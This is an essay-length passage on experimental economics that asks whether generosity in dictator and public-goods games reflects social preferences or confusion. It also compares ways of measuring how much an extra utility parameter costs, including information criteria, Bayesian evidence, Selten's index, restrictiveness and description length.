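Passing the test also doesn't show that someone wants the stranger to have money. A man who keeps every token passes perfectly. So would a woman who gives only to impress the experimenter, if she thinks larger gifts are more impressive and gives less when giving costs more. A utility function that includes *y* would fit her choices, even though she values the stranger's money only as a means to the experimenter's admiration. Consistency is good evidence that people aren't giving at random or misunderstanding the game, but it can't distinguish a terminal value from an instrumental one that leads to the same choices at the same prices.

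### What the money terms leave out

To test why responders reject low offers in the ultimatum game, Sally Blount varied the source of the offer rather than the amounts of money. In her 1995 experiment, a random device sometimes made the offer in place of the proposer, and the responder knew which had made it. If responders reject low offers only because they dislike getting less than the other player, the source shouldn't matter. Some responders did reject unequal offers from the random device, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer.

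Fehr and Schmidt took this to mean that a responder's *α* isn't the same in both situations. They say their parameters don't explain why people dislike inequality, and allow that a positive *α* may partly reflect a wish to punish bad intentions. That keeps the model usable wherever people make deliberate offers. But *α* may then combine a desire for equality with a desire for retaliation, and a function of the two amounts alone doesn't fit all the choices. As with Sen's dinner guest, the analyst has to describe the outcome more fully, this time as "$2 from someone who could have offered $5".

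In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes ran a dictator game in which they gave dictators $10 to divide, then offered them the chance to leave with $9 instead. If a dictator left, the other person would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game. About a third of the dictators took the $9.

No function that Andreoni and Miller's test could reveal, and no values of *α* and *β* that Fehr and Schmidt allow, can explain that choice. A dictator who stayed could have kept all $10 if he wanted the money for himself, or kept $9 and given away $1 if he wanted the stranger to have some. Leaving gives the dictator less than the first option and the stranger less than the second. Paying a dollar to leave makes sense for someone who would have felt obliged to give, or who minded what the stranger would think of him.

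The quiet exit works like the easy escape in Batson's experiments, but most of Batson's observers who felt empathy for Elaine stayed to help her, whereas many dictators paid to leave a stranger they knew nothing about. The two thirds who stayed weren't necessarily more concerned about the stranger, because anyone content to keep the whole $10 with the stranger's knowledge also had no reason to pay for the exit.

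## Contributing to a common pool: generosity or misunderstanding

A player in the dictator game who has $10 almost certainly understands that he loses whatever he gives away. Economists also study generosity with the public-goods game, which is easier to misunderstand. Each member of a group gets some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter then increases the pool and divides it equally among the members, whether or not they contributed.

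In *The determinants of trust* (2024), a study of six OECD countries, each member of a group of four had 10 units of currency, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6. Each unit in the pool therefore returned 0.4 to every member. A unit costs its contributor 0.6, because he gets 0.4 back, and brings the other three 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, they all end up with 16 units instead of 10. But a player who cares only about his own money does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Economists call this free-riding. With *U = x + w·y*, where *y* is now the total that goes to the other three, contributing is worthwhile when

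*0.4 + 1.2w > 1, so w > 1/2*

Because the game is linear, every unit contributed has the same effect. Someone with a fixed *w* above one half should therefore contribute everything, and someone with a lower *w* should contribute nothing, however much the others put in.

In practice, players usually contribute about half their money at first and 15 to 25 per cent by the tenth round (Andreoni, 1995, *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*). Contributions also decline when the experimenter reshuffles the groups after every round so that nobody can build a reputation. About 60 per cent of players are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when the others do. Experimenters often measure this with the "strategy method", asking each player how much he would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others.

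One explanation is that conditional cooperators care about fairness, perhaps because they dislike being ahead or behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's function. They contribute in the hope that others will, find that some free-ride, and give less next time. The other explanation is that players want only money but don't understand how to get it, and contribute less as they learn. Andreoni pointed out that a confused selfish player can err only by giving too much, because the selfish choice is zero and nobody can contribute less. Such mistakes look like generosity and don't average out.

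### Removing the reasons for kindness

In an experiment with 120 economics students, Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion. The students played ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens each per round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, and half a cent to each of the five if the player put it in the pool. One third of the students played this ordinary version. Another third played for prizes that depended on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Free-riding was still the best way to make money. The remaining students learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings, so Andreoni could check whether knowing their rank changed their behaviour by itself.

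The five prizes always added up to $4, so any money a player lost by contributing went to the other four. An altruist who understood this would contribute only if *w* were above 1, compared with 1/4 in the ordinary version.

| Players who contributed anything | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Ordinary pay, with information about rank | 90% | 65% | 35% |
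| Pay by rank | 65% | 20% | 7.5% |

Andreoni classed people who contributed even when he paid them by rank as confused. When he told people their rank but paid them in the ordinary way, more of them contributed, and he attributed the increase to kindness. Averaged over the ten rounds, kindness accounted for 43 per cent of the cooperation in the ordinary game and confusion for 33 per cent, while the rest could have been either. He summarised this as about half kindness and half confusion. Confusion fell quickly in the first five rounds while kindness grew, and Andreoni suggested that the later decline in cooperation came from "frustrated attempts at kindness".

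Andreoni's method probably overstates confusion a little. One student paid by rank contributed nothing for five rounds and then gave all his tokens to "give others a chance". He understood the game, but the method classified him as confused.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 students play in groups of four and 32 others each play with three computers. They told the second group that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and what the total was, before the students chose how much to contribute. Students contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 per cent when playing with computers. If confusion was equally common in both conditions, it accounted for 54 per cent of the tokens contributed in the human groups.

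Houser and Kurzban agreed with Andreoni about the average but not about the decline. Contributions in the human groups fell from 62 per cent to 51, and those to computers fell from 46 to 14. The gap, which they attributed to social motives, grew from 16 percentage points to 37. They concluded that reduced confusion could explain the whole decline.

The gap may not all come from concern for others. The human groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish player might have contributed early on to encourage the others to do the same. But he had no such reason in the final round, when the gap was still 37 points. At least some players therefore seem to have wanted something other than money for themselves, unless playing with people was also more confusing than playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban thought it might have been, because the incentives may have been easier to see in the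 computer version.

### Players who didn't know they had partners

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*, hid the partners from some participants instead of replacing them. These participants thought they were putting virtual coins into a "black box" that gave uncertain returns, but they were playing a public-goods game with one another. Others played the standard game or an "enhanced" version that also showed players after each round how contributions had benefited the rest of the group. Live Science reported that 236 people took part.

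People contributed about as much to the black box as in the standard game, although they didn't know anybody else could benefit. Those in the enhanced version contributed less.

The similarity between the black box and the standard game is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who knows nothing about a box may well put in half his coins to see what happens, while someone who has read the rules of the standard game may contribute half for a different reason. The enhanced version is harder to reconcile with a fixed, positive *w*, since reminding altruists that they are helping shouldn't make them stop. Players who dislike being behind might still stop, because information about other people's earnings can show them that free-riders are doing better.

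If confused players learn from their earnings, how fast contributions fall should depend on what players are shown. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested this with 616 people in Switzerland by separating information about groupmates' decisions from information about a player's own payoff. Contributions declined most when players saw their payoffs. Disappointed altruists could also respond to payoffs, since a player who understands the game can work out from his payoff how much the others gave, but they should respond at least as strongly when they see the others' decisions directly.

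Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, looked for the same kind of learning in 237 published games with 17,940 participants. They found that contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs. A player whose earnings depend mostly on his own choice can easily notice that contributing loses money. If his earnings depend mostly on what the others do, he may contribute in a round when he happens to earn a lot and wrongly conclude that contributing made him money.

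### Matching the contributions of computers

In 2016, Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West tested whether conditional cooperation is good evidence against confusion. It had seemed to be, because it looks like a deliberate response to other people. They used the strategy method with computer partners, and *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half the players were still conditional cooperators, although nobody else benefited from their contributions. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. In a 2016 University of Oxford press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew said that researchers had "too much confidence" in the ability of economic games to measure social preferences.

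That study was small and didn't compare each person's strategy when playing with people to their strategy when playing with computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) made that comparison with 845 participants in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*. Each participant had 20 units to divide in each game. The researchers explained that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant would earn money.

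| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average share contributed | 34% | 30% |

Only 7 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and free-rode with computers, as someone who understood the game and wanted fair outcomes would do. Another 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Some participants had a form already filled in with zeros, so they could free-ride without typing anything, but 70 per cent of them still changed the numbers to give the computers something.

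The 7 per cent figure comes from a strict test, which leaves out anyone who gave generously to people and a little to computers, even if both motives were at work. The average contributions avoid this problem but offer little more support for social motives. Subtracting contributions to computers from contributions to people, as Houser and Kurzban did, leaves only about a ninth of the giving to social motives, compared with nearly half in their experiment.

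Burton-Chellew and colleagues suggest that many players mistake the game for one in which contributing pays if enough others do it too. Someone who believed this would sensibly contribute more when the computers do. They also consider that people may have such a strong habit of cooperating that they do it even when it benefits nobody. Habit would be a different explanation from confusion, but it wouldn't let us infer people's values from their contributions either. If habit makes people cooperate with computers, it may also make them cooperate with strangers in a laboratory.

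Another standard piece of evidence for altruism is that, after contributions have fallen, a surprise announcement that the game will start again briefly raises them. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Trento, attributes this effect instead to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. The effect still occurs when people play with computer partners, but it disappears when players can't see one another's contributions and so can't encourage others to give by giving themselves.

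### Replies from defenders of social preferences

Camerer (2013) replied to the black-box study in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, arguing that evidence from many experimental treatments, different cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. This is a reasonable argument against explaining all apparent generosity as confusion, but it doesn't show how much of the money in a particular pool was given out of generosity. Defenders of social preferences have also objected that hiding the game, or having people play it with computers, makes it a different game, in which people may behave differently for unknown reasons.

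A more direct test is to explain the game better. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. Selfish players who had been contributing out of confusion should then have stopped, if they understood and believed what they were told. The information had no statistically significant effect on participants' contributions or on how they responded to others, and the researchers concluded that confusion about the best strategy was unlikely to explain the usual pattern.

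Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made participants pass a quiz about the incentives before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one study and 4 per cent in another gave a wrong answer when asked how much a player should contribute to maximise his own benefit if the others contribute 30 units. Participants still contributed when playing with computers, which Wang and colleagues thought might be due mainly to social norms.

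But in the second study, 74 per cent gave the wrong answer to the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. It asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, argue that someone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A player might know that zero is best if the others have already given 30 units, but still believe that her contribution could influence theirs within the round.

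Wang's group found no significant correlation between wrong answers to this question and types of behaviour, but Strømland and colleagues point out that a sample of 72 was too small to settle whether there is one. They cite an earlier study by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Hansen and Erik Wengström, in which about 40 per cent of 2,042 people misunderstood the selfish strategy even after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang's group had no comparison group with an easier quiz, so they couldn't show that their quiz had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't establish what 74 per cent of their participants were thinking.

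Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, may provide better evidence that conditional cooperators know what they are doing. They varied the returns from the pool and found that these players matched others' contributions only when doing so made the group better off. With four players, for example, a return of 0.4 each turns one unit into 1.6, while a return of 0.2 each turns it into 0.8. Someone who only wants equal earnings should match in both cases, and so should someone who copies others because he is confused. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperators are following a social norm. However, some players may still have thought that matching would make money for them when the return was high and not when it was low, which would be a more intelligent mistake than blind copying.

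### Whether error is the simpler assumption

In a popular article about his research, Burton-Chellew observed that economists who find people contributing too much usually keep the assumption that people are rational and drop the assumption that they are selfish. They could do the reverse. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people make inconsistent choices that leave them worse off, even when nobody else is involved, so there are grounds outside this game for assuming that players make errors.

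Assumptions that both sides need don't count under the rule in SilasBarta's footnote, so this seems to favour self-interest with error. But "people sometimes make mistakes" doesn't predict any particular contribution unless we add free parameters for which mistakes people make and how often.

A common way to model random error is the logit rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always. If a player decides about one unit at a time in the game with four players, the chance that he contributes it is

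*P = 1 / (1 + e^((0.6 − 1.2w)/μ))*

where *μ* measures how error-prone he is. When *μ* is close to zero, he almost always makes the better choice, and when it is very large, he might as well toss a coin. Suppose he contributes 40 per cent of his units. A purely selfish player with *μ* at 1.48 would do this, but so would a player with *w* at 0.33 and *μ* at 0.5. The first account has one parameter fewer, but its single parameter has to be nearly three times as large.

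Changing the game separates them:

| Player | Ordinary game | Others' gain doubled, own cost unchanged | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with more error (*w* = 0, *μ* = 1.48) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Some concern for others, with less error (*w* = 0.33, *μ* = 0.5) | 40% | 60% | 23% |

The column for computers assumes that players are as error-prone with computers as with people. The other test can use human partners. Goeree et al. (2002) varied the return to the contributor separately from the return to everyone else, and estimated altruism and error together. Contributions tended to rise with the benefit to others, which random error can't explain if the contributor's own cost stays the same. They also found that people differed in how much weight they put on others' earnings.

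Raising everybody's return is less informative, because it makes contributing cheaper as well as more helpful, so both players in the table should contribute more. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), however, higher returns had no significant effect on contributions to games that people played only once. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, though people who misunderstand a game don't always know it. The lack of a significant effect is hard to reconcile with either a fixed *w* or the logit rule.

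Random error also can't explain conditional cooperation. Contributing a unit costs a selfish player 0.6 whether the others give nothing or everything, so his mistakes should be equally common in both cases. To explain why he matches them, the confusion account needs a specific false belief, that contributing pays better when others contribute. It also needs a number for how much better he thinks it pays, while the fairness account needs one for how much he cares about matching. As with the buffet guest who reached for an apple, we can put the same adjustment into either his beliefs or his utilities, and neither account has fewer parameters.

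The false belief also explains why people match computers, and why contributions fall when players can see what they earn. A defender of social preferences has to add a norm or a habit to explain generosity towards machines. But the false belief should disappear when someone explains the game properly, and Granulo and his colleagues' participants kept contributing after being told the selfish strategy. Anyone who says they didn't take in the explanation is adding another assumption.

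In Narain's *Confusion about money*, an Oxford article on a related study, Burton-Chellew says that current evidence from these games can't support claims of altruism, but that the results don't necessarily show that people are selfish. Estimates of *w* are particularly vulnerable to players' mistakes. An economist who assumed that players never make mistakes would infer a *w* above one half from every unit contributed in the four-player game. The same method would imply that 83 per cent of Burton-Chellew and colleagues' 845 participants cared about the welfare of a computer.

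## Measuring what an extra term costs

A selfish player who makes many mistakes and a mildly altruistic player who makes fewer can both contribute 40 per cent of their units in a public-goods game. The selfish account has one fewer parameter. To decide how much this should count in its favour, we need a numerical measure of how much less it assumes.

People disagree about what to count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, one theory might be simpler than another because it postulates fewer entities, causes or processes, has fewer adjustable parameters, makes fewer extraneous assumptions, or gives a more unified explanation. Economists have also counted the preference rankings an account needs and measured how much behaviour it rules out.

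### Counting preference orderings

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) start with a record of what someone would choose from every possible menu. If one ranking of the options explains all the choices, the person is rational in the economist's usual sense. If not, Kalai and his colleagues look for the fewest rankings needed for every choice to be the best option on its menu according to at least one of them.

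A diner might choose chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes produces both choices, so explaining them with rankings takes two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may think that a restaurant serving frog's legs is likely to cook steak well.

Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among *N* options. Take any option *b* that she doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other *N* − 1 options, write a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. When she chooses something other than *b*, the ranking with her choice at the top explains it. When she chooses *b*, the menu must be missing some other option, and the ranking with that option at the top explains her choice, since *b* comes next.

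With three dishes, therefore, two rankings can explain any behaviour. There are 24 ways of choosing from the menus with two or three of the dishes. Six fit a single ranking, and the other 18 need two. So a two-ranking explanation of the diner rules out nothing if the restaurant only ever serves these three dishes. It would be much more impressive if he chose among 20 dishes and still needed only two rankings, because he could have needed as many as 19. Kalai and colleagues show that as the number of dishes *N* grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need the maximum of *N* − 1 rankings tends to one.

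But a person can want several things and still have only one ranking. Someone who maximises *x + w·y* has a single ranking of outcomes whatever *w* is, so an other-regarding term adds nothing by this measure. Kalai and colleagues give two examples that make a similar point. One person does the most moral thing available unless it would be too bad for him, in which case he does what is best for himself. Explaining his choices typically takes two rankings. Another person does the most moral thing available unless even that isn't very moral, in which case he does what is best for himself. He has the same two motives, but a single ranking explains his choices.

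Counting rankings can also make a simple motive look complicated. Sen's dinner guest, who avoids the largest apple, in effect takes the second-largest. With three apples he needs two rankings, but with 100 he would need seven, because the number for a "second-best" chooser is log₂ *N*, rounded up. A voter who always prefers the middle candidate in any group drawn from 100, ordered from left to right, would need more than 40 rankings, and possibly as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude, and suggest that the voter's choices may be better explained as an attempt to balance two opposing considerations.

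*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people who combine several utility functions instead of applying one at a time. Under an assumption about the scale of those functions, an analyst generally needs at most five of them ("reasons") for each departure from a single consistent ranking (a "mistake").

### Penalising parameters

More often, researchers who fit models to choices count parameters. They usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the choices people made. Adding a parameter can't lower the best log-likelihood a model can reach, so researchers subtract a penalty for each parameter.

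Under the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than ½ ln *n*, where *n* is the number of choices. With 100 choices, that is about 2.3, so the parameter must make the observed choices more than ten times as probable. Under Hirotugu Akaike's older criterion, the log-likelihood need only rise by more than 1, however many choices there are.

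Suppose a player in the public-goods game decides whether to contribute each of 50 units in the ordinary version, and contributes 20. He then does the same with 50 more units in a version that doubles the others' gain but leaves his own cost unchanged, and contributes 30. If he is selfish and makes random errors, he should contribute at the same rate in both versions. The best-fitting rate is 50 per cent, which gives a log-likelihood of −69.3. With *w* in the model, the rates can be 40 and 60 per cent, and the log-likelihood rises to −67.3.

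The improvement of 2.0 justifies *w* under Akaike's criterion but not under Schwarz's. If the player made 200 decisions in the same proportions, the improvement would double to 4.0 while Schwarz's threshold would rise only to 2.6, so *w* would be justified under both.

Both criteria treat all parameters alike, whether a parameter barely affects the predictions or allows the model to fit almost anything.

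### Spreading predictions too widely

Bayesian model comparison judges a model by how probable it made the data before anyone saw them, not by how many parameters it has. If the model has a free parameter, this probability is an average over all the parameter's possible values, weighted by how probable each value seemed beforehand.

Suppose a man has ten opportunities to give a stranger a dollar. One explanation of his choices is that he is selfish and gives only by mistake, with a probability of one in ten each time. Another is that he is generous and gives at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely beforehand. Averaged over these rates, each number of gifts from zero to ten has a probability of one in eleven.

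| Number of gifts | Probability on the selfish account | Generous account, at the rate that fits best | Generous account, averaged over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 9% |
| 4 | 1% | 25% | 9% |

If we choose the generous account's rate after seeing him give twice, it gives that result a probability of 30 per cent, against 19 per cent for the selfish account. Without that choice, two gifts are about twice as probable under the selfish account, because the generous account spread its predictions over many outcomes that didn't occur, such as eight or nine gifts. Four gifts would be about eight times as probable under the generous account. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that this penalty for flexibility, which statisticians call the "Occam factor", needs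 no explicit term for complexity.

The result depends on the range of rates chosen in advance. If the generous account allows only rates from 0 to 40 per cent, the probability of two gifts rises from 9 to 20 per cent and the generous account narrowly wins, even though it still has one free parameter and the man has still given twice. Defenders of either account therefore have to choose the range before seeing the gifts, much as Shaked demanded of Fehr and Schmidt.

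### Measuring what a model rules out

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a more direct measure in 1991. It is the proportion of observations that a theory gets right (its hit rate) minus the proportion of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows every outcome has a hit rate of 1, but its score is 1 − 1 = 0.

In the ultimatum game, for example, about 70 per cent of offers were for 40 to 50 per cent of the money, a range that covers a tenth of the possible offers. The theory that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent therefore scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The theory that nobody offers more than half is almost always right but allows half the possible offers, so it scores a little under 0.5. Only about 3 per cent of offers were for less than a fifth of the money, so the theory that proposers offer less than a fifth scores 0.03 − 0.2 = −0.17, which is worse than having no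 theory.

Selten's index is useful when nearly everyone passes a test of rationality. Suppose a shopper always spends her whole budget, and it doubles while prices stay the same. She couldn't have afforded her new basket before, so she can't contradict her earlier choice whatever she buys. Her hit rate is 1, but so is the proportion of possible purchases that would have passed.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, used Selten's measure to find out whether consumers' consistency supported economic theory or whether almost any purchases would have passed the test. They applied it to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and found that it could radically change how successful the theory seemed.

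Andreoni and Miller's test of giving was fairly demanding by the same measure. About 90 per cent of their participants passed, compared with roughly a quarter of people choosing at random, which gives a score of about 0.65.

Einsiedler notes that the index is less informative about theories written as equations with parameters. For example, a theory with three parameters might predict the exact amounts at which people value 25 gambles. Varying the parameters produces only a surface within the 25-dimensional space of possible answers. Because that surface has no volume, the theory appears maximally restrictive even if it comes very close to almost every possible set of answers.

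Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, avoid this problem by measuring how closely a model can fit invented data. They generate random datasets that satisfy some basic conditions, fit the model to each one, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline:

*restrictiveness = model's average error ÷ baseline's average error*

A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits the invented data no better than the baseline.

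They illustrate the difference from Selten's measure with two models of a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first model requires the second number to be larger than the first. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chequerboard and allows only pairs on the black squares. Each model allows half the possible pairs, so Selten's measure gives them the same score. But every pair on a white square is very close to a black square, so the chequerboard model's restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

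Fudenberg and colleagues pair restrictiveness with "completeness", the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieves on real data. They compared two theories of risky choice using 179 people's valuations of 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. Their version of cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly, has three parameters. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike results worse than the gamble was worth to them, has two.

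Prospect theory was 95 per cent complete and disappointment aversion only 27 per cent, but prospect theory was also less restrictive, at 0.28 compared with 0.47. It fitted even invented valuations with only about a quarter of the baseline's error, as long as better gambles received higher valuations, so some of its success with real people came from its flexibility. For gambles with six possible prizes, its restrictiveness rose to 0.83, so how restrictive a model is can depend on the situations it is applied to.

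The number of parameters was a poor guide to restrictiveness. Two models of how people play unfamiliar games had nearly the same restrictiveness, 0.970 for the one with a single parameter and 0.971 for the one with two. Fudenberg and colleagues also mention that a researcher has used the measure on models of bargaining with inequity aversion.

### Flexibility in the search and in the parameter values

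An analyst who tries dozens of utility functions and reports the one that fits has had more freedom to fit the data than that function's parameters alone provide. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, therefore measure the restrictiveness of a whole procedure for producing predictions. They had a language model write programs to predict people's valuations of gambles. In the first procedure, the model ran no code and used its lowest thinking and effort settings. In the second, it used high effort and could run code for up to 20 rounds before submitting a program. Both procedures were about 99 per cent complete on the real data, but the second was much more flexible, with a restrictiveness on invented data of 0.025, compared with 0.328 for the first. Most of this gap doesn't depend on running code. With high effort and more thinking but no code, restrictiveness was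 0.087, and completeness was still about 99 per cent.

A high score is harder to interpret for a procedure than for an equation. It may mean that the procedure rules out a lot, or just that it is bad at finding a good fit. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn that the language model may have been trained on the real data, because the data are public.

The same paper shows how little a parameter can contribute. When Fudenberg, Gao and You fixed one of prospect theory's three parameters, its restrictiveness rose from 0.123 to 0.584, but its completeness hardly changed. (The full theory scored 0.123 here instead of 0.28 because they generated the invented data over a continuous range of gambles.) If *w* were like that parameter, a researcher would have good reason to leave it out even though it improved the fit slightly.

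Einsiedler argues that a theory includes the parameter values researchers consider plausible, as well as its equations. She draws values at random from ranges based on earlier studies, without fitting them to the new data. With values drawn this way, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, but disappointment aversion kept only 3 per cent. The equations alone ruled out little behaviour, and the plausible ranges ruled out most of what remained.

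Specifying a range for *w*, the weight a person puts on someone else's money, before an experiment could make an other-regarding term much less permissive than it looks. The claim that most people's *w* for a stranger is between 0.1 and 0.4 excludes a great deal, and the experiment can prove it wrong, whereas the claim that people put some weight on a stranger's money excludes very little.

### Why simplicity should count at all

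Simpler theories are easier to remember, use and test. In *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober says the hard problem is why simplicity should be relevant to what the world is like. He proposes two "parsimony paradigms" in which simplicity can be relevant, one based on likelihoods and the other on model selection in statistics.

A simpler theory can have a higher likelihood, meaning that it makes the observations more probable. Suppose half of all people have a single decision rule that makes them honourable, grateful and loyal, and the rest are none of these. A person chosen at random then shows all three traits with probability 1/2. If honour, gratitude and loyalty are instead three independent values, each held by half of all people, that probability is 1/8. Observing all three in one person therefore favours the single rule by four to one, though one person who was grateful but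 disloyal would refute that rule. Evidence that the traits occur together would support SilasBarta's hope that one decision rule could replace many terminal values.

In this example the single rule is better supported because it predicts that the three traits go together, and its simplicity adds no further support. If it predicted the same mixture of traits as the three separate values, its likelihood would be no higher than theirs.

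Model selection offers a reason to prefer a simpler model even when a complicated one fits the data better. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, Forster and Sober (1994) use a result of Akaike's to argue that data can support a choice between simple and complicated curves, because we can estimate how accurately each will predict. People had traditionally assumed that the choice had to rest on prior probabilities, background theory or a preference for simplicity itself.

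Akaike's result depends on a fitted parameter picking up noise as well as any real pattern. Suppose a woman is equally likely to give or refuse each time a stranger asks, and happens to give 56 times out of 100. A model that sets her rate at 56 per cent has a log-likelihood 0.72 higher than one that sets it at 50. But over the next 100 requests she will give 50 times on average, so the 56 per cent model's expected log-likelihood is 0.73 lower. On average, an unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on the old data and lowers it by about half a unit on new data. Akaike's deduction of 1 corrects for the difference.

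This argument applies only to new data of the same kind as the old, so we can't use it to judge whether a model fitted to gifts made in public will predict gifts made in secret. It also depends on noise, meaning random variation that someone could mistake for a pattern. There is none in the rescue case, because everyone whom Omega rescues pays the cent.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer restrictive models for a different reason. Economists want to apply models in related but not identical settings, and a very flexible model may fit one dataset by learning details peculiar to it. If a model that rules out a great deal still fits, we have more reason to expect it to work elsewhere. They cite work by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues in which flexible machine-learning models of risky choice transferred less well to new settings than economic models did.

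One can also hold that simpler hypotheses are more probable before any data come in. That view would favour them even if they didn't predict better, but it needs a justification that Akaike's theorem doesn't provide.

### When the predictions are identical

In the earlier example, a man gives up $1 so that a stranger gets $3. On one account he gives if his *w* is above one third, and on the other if he thinks the chance of getting the $3 back is above one third. We assume that each of these numbers is equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0 to 1.

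The probability that he gives is 2/3 on both accounts. If the stranger gets $2 instead, and would repay $2, it is 1/2 on both. The probability that he gives at three to one but refuses at two to one is 1/6 on both accounts. The likelihoods will be equal however many such choices we observe.

By Bayes' theorem,

*odds after the data = odds before the data × ratio of the likelihoods*

and the ratio here is always 1. Anyone who started out thinking kindness four times as probable as hope of repayment will still think so after a thousand gifts, and so will anyone who started out thinking the reverse. Selten's index and the restrictiveness measure are no help either, since they depend only on which choices an account allows and which choices people make. Even the number of rankings will be the same.

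The accounts also predict the same choices here, so telling them apart requires either a situation where their predictions differ, such as the anonymous gift, or evidence other than choices.

The information criteria give no good reason to reject an account for having an extra parameter if that parameter doesn't change what the account can predict. Suppose someone splits *w* into two numbers, one for sympathy and one for duty, and only their sum affects the man's choices. With 100 choices, Schwarz's criterion deducts 2.3 for the extra number. But Schwarz's formula approximates Bayesian model comparison on the assumption that the data can determine every parameter, and here they can determine only the sum. If we average over the possible values instead, with the same prior for the sum as we had for *w*, the probability of the data doesn't change. Akaike's reason for a deduction doesn't apply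 either, because splitting *w* doesn't help the model fit any more noise.

### Description length

One general way to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability is to base the prior on description length, the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest program or code that states the hypothesis. In a common version, each additional bit halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

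Description length is another way to weigh simplicity against fit. One adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of a code for the observed choices, given the hypothesis. A choice with a predicted probability of 50 per cent takes 1 bit, and one with 90 per cent takes about 0.15 bits. For the public-goods player, adding *w* shortens the code for his 100 choices by 2.9 bits. If it takes 4 bits to state *w* precisely enough, the term isn't worth including. With 200 choices, it would save 5.8 bits and be worth including.

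When two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the choices, the code for the choices is equally long under both, so the shorter hypothesis is preferred, however small the difference. But the lengths of the hypotheses depend on the language they are written in, so this may not reliably break the ties that the other measures couldn't.

The hitchhiker pays whether he wants his rescuer to have the money or is selfish and follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. Which explanation is more probable depends on the language used to state them. In a language with a short word for wanting someone else to gain but no word for the decision theory, the first explanation might take 5 bits and the second 25. The 20-bit difference makes the first about a million times as probable. A language with a short word for the decision theory and none for the desire could reverse the lengths,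 and therefore the probabilities.

A theorem limits this dependence for general-purpose programming languages. A program in one language can always run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by no more than the length of a translator. That length is fixed, whatever the hypothesis. If two hypotheses make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh it. But if their predictions are identical, no amount of data will. A translator can also be much longer than a statement about one hitchhiker's motives, in which case the theorem allows either account to be the shorter one. (There is a practical difficulty as well, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program.)

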